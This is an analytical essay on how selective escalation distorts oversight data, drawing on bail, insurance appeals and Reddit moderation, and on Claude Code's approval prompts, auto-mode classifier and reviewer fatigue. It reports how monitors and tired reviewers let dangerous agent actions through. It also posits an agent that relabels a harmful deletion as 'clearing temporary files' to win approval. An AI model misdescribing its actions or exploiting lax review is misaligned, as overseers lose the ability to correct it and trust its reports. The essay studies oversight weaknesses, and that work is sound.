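For example, suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Judges release the 600 who make a good impression in court, and 60 of them reoffend, or 10%. If 160 of the 400 detained defendants would also have reoffended, the rate for the whole group is 22%. The court can't find out how many of the 400 would have reoffended, because they were in jail.

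Escalation creates a similar gap. D is now 1 when the system hands the case over, and Y records whether a careful reviewer would reject the action. Escalation data lack the cases in which the system was most confident, unlike bail data, which lack the people judges trusted least.

A standard correction weights each labeled case by 1/P(D = 1 | X), the inverse of its chance of getting a label. If reviewers see one in ten cases of some kind, each reviewed case counts as ten. For this to work, X must include everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome. The correction fails in the example above because the judges reacted to something missing from the records.

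Weighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If none are released, their weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and there would be no labeled cases to apply it to. A model can still produce a risk score for them, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes.

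Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 unusual actions and 9,000 routine ones. It escalates a random tenth of the unusual actions, and the reviewer rejects 20 of those 100. Counting each rejection as ten gives a sound estimate of 200 unacceptable actions among the unusual ones. But if the agent never escalates a routine action, no weighting can show how many of the other 9,000 are unacceptable. A strict confidence threshold makes this worse, because each case's chance of review is then either 0 or 1. Every reviewed case therefore gets a weight of 1, so the weighting corrects nothing.

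The resulting errors may not show up in the labeled data. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The outcome they studied, whether a child later went to live outside the home, was known only for investigated calls. In one experiment, the researchers altered the records so that every call with a 90% or lower chance of investigation counted as uninvestigated and safe. A model trained on the remaining outcomes did poorly on the uninvestigated calls, and a test limited to calls with known outcomes did not reveal this. In the real records, the model gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that staff were confident about dismissing, so the problem may have been small there.

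### When a system learns only from the cases it hands over

Selective labels can cause more lasting damage if a system adjusts its deferral rule as it runs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a queue of human experts. Each answer comes with a confidence level, such as how many of the model's repeated attempts agree. The model's accuracy at each level is unknown at the start, and the system can estimate it only from the questions it hands over, once an expert has reached them in the queue.

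Suppose the system should hand over questions whenever the model's accuracy is below 80%, and the true accuracy at one confidence level is 70%. The model has a 17% chance of being right in all of the first five cases that experts review at that level. If that happened, a system that estimated accuracy from those cases alone would put it at 100% and stop handing over such questions. Experts would then never find the errors that could correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low does less lasting harm, because the system keeps handing over cases and learning from them.

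Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy the evidence reasonably allows. It hands over many questions at first and stops once enough reviews show that the model is reliable. If the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from having to learn the accuracies grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. But the proof assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant. If the model later got worse at a level the system had stopped checking, there would be few new reviews to reveal it.

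The length of the queue also affects which questions experts see. Each handover can delay later ones, so the best policy depends on the backlog. When the queue is full, the system can't hand over anything. A doubtful answer that would go to an expert on a quiet day might therefore go straight to the user on a busy one.

### How lopsided cases affect the reviewer

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. Other work on deferral allows for human error but usually assumes that people's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system sends them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption and found evidence against it.

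One study tested which cases three deferral systems hand to a person, using chest X-rays in which the task was to detect a collapsed lung. The rarer of the two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. One system deferred when its confidence was low, another compared its confidence with a prediction of the person's accuracy, and a third learned to classify and defer jointly. At 90% coverage, the systems handed over about a tenth of all the X-rays but between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, an X-ray in the rare class was four to six times as likely to reach a person as one in the common class, but the rare class still made up only 12–16% of the deferred X-rays.

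With fewer training examples of a class, a model can become less confident about that class and more likely to defer its cases. When Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class from three other data sets, that class made up a larger share of the deferred cases. With galaxy images, its share rose from 51% to 90% for the jointly trained system.

They then tested how a lopsided set affects people. In an online experiment, 226 participants each sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. The jointly trained system had deferred all of these images. Some participants saw an even mix, and others saw sets in which 90% of the images were of one kind. Nobody received feedback during the task.

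| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% |
| Half of each | 72% | About 78% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | About 65% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the overall averages for those groups. Participants were less accurate on whichever kind of image they saw most. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain this, because the images came from the same two pools. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, because accuracy stayed steady throughout the task.

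This result is the opposite of the pattern found in visual search research, where airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest a test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "A" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may start to doubt themselves and switch to a wrong answer, because they expect the answers to be mixed. Participants may likewise have expected a more even mix of galaxies.

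As evidence, Pesenti and colleagues looked at when participants switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided sets, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers, but the balanced set did not show this pattern. They call the analysis exploratory and the explanation unproven.

The evidence from runs is weaker than it seems, because changes of answer could be less accurate after long runs even if people had no expectations about patterns. In a lopsided set, long runs usually consist of the common answer, so the next change is to the rare answer, which is usually wrong because few such images exist. Someone who judged each image independently, with the accuracies in the top row of the table, would be right in 64% of changes after a single answer and 43% after a run of five.

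The overall mix of answers supports the explanation better. The accuracies imply that when 90% of the galaxies shown were smooth, participants called only about 57% of all the galaxies smooth. With the balanced group's accuracy, they would have called 67% smooth. So their answers were closer to an even split than their ability to tell the galaxies apart would explain.

The participants were members of the public looking at galaxies, and experienced reviewers who get feedback may behave differently. If the effect carries over to AI agents, a reviewer who receives mostly unacceptable actions would wrongly approve more of them than one who sees an even mix. Changing the escalation rule could then change the verdicts on identical cases.

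### A fraud agent that never asked for help

A small experiment on financial fraud shows how misleading a few escalated cases can be. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested an agent running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 60 simulated mobile payments, half of them fraudulent. A conventional classifier had given each payment a middling fraud score, between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

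The agent was right in 39 cases and never escalated. The classifier alone was right in 43, counting any score of at least 0.5 as fraud. The agent's answer differed from the classifier's eight times, correcting two errors and introducing six. Each time, the agent cleared a payment because the payment resembled the closest legitimate example more than the closest fraudulent one.

Sharma then applied a rule that would send a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was not close to 0.5. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. A reviewer would have overturned 100% of the escalated decisions, although the agent's error rate across all 60 cases was 35%. An overseer might also have thought the rule used review time efficiently, without knowing that the agent's other 19 errors had not been sent for review.

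Better settings for this rule would not have caught most of those 19. In 15 of them, the classifier made the same mistake as the agent, so the rule had no disagreement to detect. In the other four, the two disagreed, but the classifier's score was too close to 0.5 to trigger a review. Sharma designed the rule after inspecting the same 60 cases, so even its two successes are weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

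### When patients contest a denial

American health insurance provides unusually large numbers on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's Medicare program, and they require approval in advance for many expensive treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organization, uses data that insurers must report to the government:

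| Advance approval in 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million |
| Requests denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that reversed the denial in full or in part | 80.7% |

These figures cover decisions by people as well as software. They imply about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. The other 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

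Out of every 1,000 denials, patients and doctors appealed 115, and insurers reversed 93, or about four in five of those appealed. If the appeals included every wrong denial, the error rate across all denials was 9%. If the appealed denials were typical of the rest, about 810 of the 1,000 were wrong. The published numbers fit both possibilities equally well, so they don't show what share of all denials were wrong.

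Changes over time suggest that 9% is too low. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80% every year. If the appeals in 2019 had already included nearly all the strong cases, the extra appeals should mostly have failed and pulled the rate down. Many of the denials that nobody appealed could therefore probably have been overturned too, although the mix of denials may also have changed.

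A reversal does not always mean the original decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked required documents, in which case the insurer may have decided correctly on the information it had. Reviewers can also uphold a bad denial. The overturn rate leaves out any mistakes among the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full.

Comparisons between insurers have the same weakness. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the denials that people appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%. Centene may have made worse initial decisions, had a more generous appeals department, or had an appeals process that discouraged all but the strongest cases.

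### Where the alleged 90% error rate comes from

In 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the model to cut off care and knew that it had a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the figure was still circulating on social media as breaking news in September 2026.

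The plaintiffs allege that internal appeals and administrative law judges reverse more than 90% of patient claim denials, and they treat this overturn rate as proof that the model is inaccurate. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it to be true but don't claim direct knowledge.

The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 out of every 100,000 denials and win about 180 of the appeals. The other 99,800 denials would never get a second decision. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

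The 0.2% figure is doubtful here because it comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, the share of advance approval denials that people appealed in 2024 was more than fifty times as high.

The plaintiffs also allege that when a patient's case reaches a judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay. They argue that the company pays the few people who persist in order to keep its wider practices out of court, which would be a serious problem. If UnitedHealth does usually concede, many of the reversals resemble settlements in which no judge examined whether the denial was right, and the overturn rate is a worse measure of the model's accuracy.

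The success rate was very different among the first five patients the complaint describes, who made at least twelve appeals and won only two. This rate is no better as an estimate, because people who won their appeals and received their care had less reason to join a lawsuit.

UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left that question for later in the case but required the company to hand over documents about how it developed and used the model. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the company behind it. That comparison does not depend on who appealed, so it avoids the selection effect in the 90% figure, but it does not show how many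 of the additional denials were wrong.

### How the appeal process changes the overturn rate

A randomized experiment on Reddit shows that an organization can change its overturn rate without changing any of the decisions under appeal. For *AppealMod* (2023), Atreja, Im and colleagues worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. Users banned by the moderators can appeal by sending a message.

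For four months in 2022, Atreja and colleagues randomly split users who appealed into two groups. One group's appeals went straight to the moderators, as usual. In the other group, a bot first asked users to fill in a form about the rule they had broken and how they would behave in future. Moderators saw these appeals only if the user completed the form, which typically took about five minutes.

| | Usual process | With the form |
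|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share granted, of those moderators saw | 11.0% | 32.1% |
| Share granted, of all submitted | 11.0% | 9.5% |

The overturn rate among the appeals that moderators saw nearly tripled. Because assignment was random, bans in the two groups should have been about equally fair. Someone who compared only the overturn rates might have concluded that moderators had started banning far more people unfairly.

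In the form group, software rated 57 appeals as toxic, and users completed the form for only five of them. About a third of the other users in the group completed it. Atreja and colleagues also used a model trained on earlier appeals to predict each appeal's chance of success from its first message. When the predicted chance was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would finish the form were 40% higher. Chang and Hubbard's explanation for small claims in Taiwan is similar, since a process that takes more effort or money attracts mainly people who expect to win.

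The form itself may have caused some of the increase. Moderators said the answers gave them useful context, so they may have granted some appeals they would otherwise have refused. These extra approvals could also have hidden any loss of deserving appeals from people who gave up.

The experiment was too small to show that the form left the number of successful appeals unchanged. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be due to chance, but the results are also consistent with the form reducing successful appeals by about 40%. Atreja and colleagues did not collect demographic information, and they note that people whose first language is not English may have found the form harder to complete.

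## What do the approval records of coding agents show?

Claude Code has the best-documented approval record of any AI agent. Users approved 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, and 97% according to the August 2026 account. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

At least three explanations fit a rate of 97%. The agent may mostly request safe actions, such as running tests. It may predict its users well and drop whatever they would refuse. (In the one-agent model, an agent that could only ask or drop an action had an approval rate of 99.7% even though half its ideas were bad.) Or users may approve prompts without reading them. Each explanation predicts something that an overseer could check:

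| Explanation | What an overseer would find if it were true |
|---|---|
| The requested actions are safe | Experts who grade a random sample of approved actions find few bad ones |
| The agent anticipates its users | The agent considers many bad actions that it never proposes |
| Users do not read the prompts | Users approve dangerous commands that a researcher has planted |

More than one of these can be true, and we can't tell which from the approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused every dangerous command and a user who refused none would have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. Ordinary disagreements about how to do the work would easily hide that difference.

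The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. The rejection rate more than halved, perhaps because newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or because users paid less attention. The people answering prompts also changed, since Anthropic had introduced an automatic alternative by March.

Many users had themselves turned off some or all permission prompts, so the record lacks those decisions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The least cautious users therefore contribute few verdicts, and the commands that people approve most readily stop appearing. Both effects should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts, so users would probably have approved more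 than 97% if Claude Code had asked every user about every action.

### Why users reject so many plans

The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything out of habit, but not that an attentive user would reject 39% of commands. A plan sets out an approach before the work begins, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Most commands then follow from an approach the user has already accepted, so plans are more often what litigation theory calls close cases than commands are.

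Users can also see more of what they are approving. Wang and colleagues found that plans and previews of file changes were the most informative approval requests, while most prompts in commercial products showed a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 31 partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. A short command can run a long script, so even a careful reader may not know what it will do. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

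Approval of commands is also a poor measure of satisfaction with the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back in some other way, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. These developers were early adopters and may differ from the users in Anthropic's figures.

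### What developers say about their own attention

Developers' own reports suggest that inattention explains at least part of the approval rate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure that Salerno and colleagues think is probably too low.

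Skimming would do little harm if people slowed down for dangerous requests, but some may not. In the same survey, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain greater privileges. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of the 203 developers surveyed often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and 21% often did so when an agent wanted to read passwords and other sensitive files.

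Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code were only slightly more careful with approval prompts. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when an agent asked for approval, so an agent that rarely asks may not get a more careful answer when it does.

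Code review records show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The submissions did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

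Yu and colleagues consider earned trust, a growing workload and habit as explanations. They favor habit, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, since a reviewer who finds nothing to fix also has less to comment on. The records don't include a measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved and the reviewers noticed.

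### A test with 1,053 planted commands

Planting a dangerous command tests attention directly, because the researcher knows the right answer. Anthropic used a research company to hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

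The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, the model that replaces human approval in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They would have added little as a second check, since having them review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

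Performance was worse in longer sessions. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. (The galaxy sorters, by contrast, were better at spotting the rarer kind of image.)

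The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary work. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be on their own computers. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The net direction of the bias is unknown.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond their instructions. They were not software professionals, but they judged only 18 actions, each described in plain language, and seven of these were overreach. The testers, by contrast, faced one dangerous command among many technical prompts. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these features mattered most.

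In an August 2026 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant confirmation prompts do not keep people safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he called for more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims.

### How auto mode decides what reaches a person

Anthropic's March account describes how auto mode handles each action:

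1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files. It also follows the user's own allow rules, except for any it recognizes as broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
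4. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with a reason, and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
6. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in a person. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends.

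The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results, which may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs, such as whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

The second stage greatly reduces unnecessary blocks. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

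At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would need about 5,000 tool calls to accumulate twenty denials. Three denials in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but they probably cluster, because one error about the task may cause the classifier to block one reasonable attempt after another. The sessions that reach a person through this rule are therefore mostly those in which the agent keeps attempting something the classifier blocks, either because the agent is overreaching or because the classifier is wrong about what the user wants.

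This resembles litigation more closely than ordinary escalation does. The agent and the classifier each assess what the user has authorized, and the case reaches the user when their assessments keep conflicting. If the agent changes course after one denial, the dispute is settled without human review.

The rule therefore doesn't bring in a person when the classifier blocks a single dangerous attempt or wrongly allows dangerous actions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial, according to Anthropic's August account. Far fewer would have reached the limit of three or twenty.

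An approval rate for these fallback prompts would not be comparable with the earlier 97%. If users approved only half of them, we would learn a lot about disputes between the agent and the classifier, but little about the agent's ordinary conduct. This difference will matter for more products, because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

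### How the choice of cases affects the miss rate

The classifier has no single miss rate. In a pilot with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested it on simulated attacks. An outside group, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested it on tasks in which the user had left the limits of the agent's authority unstated. The results vary widely:

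| Dangerous or unauthorized actions | Share the classifier allowed |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's simulated attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
| 52 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 17% |
| 24 actions outside limits the user had not stated | 54% |

Some of the variation comes from changes to the classifier between tests, but the choice of cases clearly matters too. A command that is dangerous in any context is easier to recognize than one that is wrong only because a file belongs to a colleague.

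The 17% figure is the only one in the table from real work, and it is based on about nine misses among 52 actions. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and this sample was not random. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample contains no dangerous action that everyone overlooked. If the classifier is also more likely to miss the actions that people overlook, 17% is too low.

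Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and compare designs, which would make the result look better too. Employees may have denied some borderline actions that were not dangerous and that a classifier could reasonably allow, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. On balance, the figure is more likely to be too low than too high, but confirming that would require examining a sample of actions that raised no objection.

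In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a set of code changes without saying it could overwrite the project's history. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier counted that as permission for the new one.

Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that missing information causes many such errors. In their main test, Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 unauthorized actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%), rates too close to show that it could tell the two kinds apart. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions with a statement of the limits added to each request, the classifier blocked 92% of the unauthorized actions and only 2% of the authorized ones.

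In tests of three coding agents, 132 of 143 unauthorized actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Even a better model could not have read those rules anywhere, but the user would presumably have known them. Asking a person would be most valuable in these cases, but auto mode's fallback rule chooses cases for human review based on repeated denials instead.

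### Did auto mode reduce serious harm?

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 with manual approval to those in auto mode. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

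These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions with serious harm would number 63 per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Auto mode would look worse at any flagging rate more than about 2.6 times the manual rate, but Anthropic's account does not include the flagging rates.

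Some possible biases favor auto mode. If a blocked attempt can trigger a flag, auto mode adds flagged sessions in which no harm occurred, which lowers its percentage. People may also have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic still recommends for major changes to live systems. Other biases work against auto mode. For example, its sessions tend to run longer, so each one has more chances to go wrong. The overall direction of the bias is unknown.

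The result still counts against the idea that manual approval reliably prevents harm, because serious damage occurred in at least some flagged sessions where a person was supposed to be approving the agent's actions. Finding out which mode is safer overall would require comparing all sessions, not just flagged ones, across similar users and tasks.

### When the agent asks and when the user interrupts

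In its February 2026 study of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The one-agent model predicts this increase if complex tasks make the user's wishes harder to guess.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent asks at the right times. Anthropic notes that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may prompt others. Both counts also omit errors that the user doesn't notice and that the agent doesn't recognize it is uncertain about, since these lead to neither an interruption nor a question. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification in the sessions they studied, though their data covered several products and a different group of users.

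Anthropic also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

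That is plausible, and if it is true, fewer manual approvals do not always mean less oversight. However, people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A higher interruption rate therefore does not necessarily mean that users are catching more dangerous actions.

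### When more review lets more danger through

Turan's simulation of tiring reviewers used 125 coding agent actions, 83 of which Turan had labeled as needing approval or a block. A model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer's chance of correctly handling a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

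where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, 70% reliable after 40 and only 20% reliable from 65 onward.

A dangerous action can get through because the system never escalates it or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. For three values of C, Turan found:

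| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the lowest-scoring actions were escalated, the reviewer spent attention on them that was needed for more dangerous ones. The best escalation rate was high because the set contained many difficult cases, and two thirds of them were dangerous. In ordinary coding, where most actions are harmless, the best rate could be far lower.

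As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumptions that the reviewer starts out perfect, declines at a fixed rate and never recovers. A reviewer who took breaks, or shared the work with a colleague, could safely handle more. The planted-command experiment supports the assumption that attention declines, but its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, so the assumption of a perfect start is much too optimistic.

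Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement on the 125 actions was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If each approved exactly the actions it labeled safe, the same agent would have an approval rate of 70% with the pragmatic reviewer and 36% with the cautious one. These reviewers were simulated, but the three students who labeled the DelegationBench scenarios agreed about as poorly.

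### What an agent learns from a tired reviewer

An agent that learns from users' verdicts learns what they approve, which is a good guide to what they want only if they read the requests. An agent that always predicted approval would be right about 97% of the time with Claude Code's users. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, an agent that is 97% sure should ask only if a mistake is more than about 33 times as bad as a review.

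Tired reviewers' verdicts also make safe and dangerous requests harder to tell apart. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse about 3% of all prompts. These figures come from different groups, but if one reviewer refused 5% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones, an agent would need roughly 1,500 verdicts on each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need only a handful if the reviewer refused every dangerous command.

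*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's past decisions. Approvals for one kind of change make it less likely to ask about similar changes, and denials make it more likely. In tests, an approval rate of at least 90% also led the system to infer that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user's approval rate is well above 90%.

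Hedwig has some protection against learning from careless approval because it accounts for how carefully the developer reviews changes, enforces fixed limits and keeps some check-ins even for permissive developers. In a test with 11 operations, it checked in six times for a simulated cautious developer and four times for a permissive one. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the user may be tired.

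In the one-agent model, if an agent estimated the reviewer's standard slightly too low, the reviewer would reject nearly all its requests. But a reviewer who has stopped reading approves those requests too. The approvals then match the agent's mistaken prediction, and each one gives it more reason to stop asking.

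## Do agents change their behaviour to suit the reviewer?

There is good evidence that language models change their behaviour to suit the reviewer in training, where an automated grader scores their work. Researchers know much less about whether agents do so when they ask people for approval. Adaptation, in which an agent changes an action or how it presents the action, can mislead an overseer even when a person reviews every case.

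### Three ways to avoid a rejection

Suppose an agent is running out of disk space and considers deleting a folder of 40,000 files. It expects the reviewer to refuse because a colleague still needs some of them. The agent could drop the idea. This is filtering, because it only affects what the reviewer sees. The agent could also adapt, by proposing to delete only the temporary files in the folder or by proposing the whole deletion and calling it "clearing temporary files".

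The overseer would usually want the smaller deletion, which frees some space and harms nobody. Dropping the idea is also safe, and is the right choice if no harmless version exists. The misleading description is the worst outcome, because the reviewer then approves something they would have refused.

Suppose three agents each consider 100 large deletions, 60 of which would destroy files that someone needs. The reviewer relies on each agent's description.

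| What the agent does with the 60 harmful deletions | Requests | Approvals | Deletions that destroy needed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Reduces them to the harmless part | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Describes them as harmless | 100 | 100 | 60 |

All three agents have an approval rate of 100%. The agent that drops ideas makes fewer requests, but an overseer would notice this only if they knew how many deletions it had considered. The other two have identical approval records, so an overseer would have to check what each command deleted to tell them apart.

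Reviewing more cases would not help here, although it helps with filtering. The agent with the misleading descriptions already sent every deletion to the reviewer, and 60 of the verdicts were still wrong.

### How courts respond to the risk of reversal

American appeals courts know that the Supreme Court can reverse them but hears very few cases. Cameron, Segal and Songer (2000), in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*, modeled how each court takes the other into account in disputes over police searches. In the model, each court wants to exclude evidence if the search that produced it was more intrusive than the court's cutoff. The lower court is more liberal and has a lower cutoff. The two courts therefore disagree only about searches between the cutoffs, where the lower court wants to exclude the evidence and the higher court wants to admit it.

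The lower court knows all the facts. The higher court sees only the ruling and the public facts, such as whether the police searched a home or had a warrant. It can let the ruling stand or review the case. If it reviews the case, it loses *k*, learns the remaining facts and can reverse the ruling if it disagrees. Each court loses 1 if the final outcome is wrong by its own standard, and the lower court loses a further ε if it is reversed, because reversals are embarrassing.

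In a disputed case, the lower court can obey by admitting the evidence, which costs it 1. If it excludes the evidence instead, it loses nothing unless the higher court reviews the case, in which case it loses 1 + ε. If *r* is the chance of review, the lower court obeys when *r*(1 + ε) is more than 1, or

*r* > 1/(1 + ε).

A review chance above two thirds is enough to make the lower court obey if a reversal is half as bad as a wrong outcome. If reversals carry no embarrassment, even a 99% chance of review is not enough.

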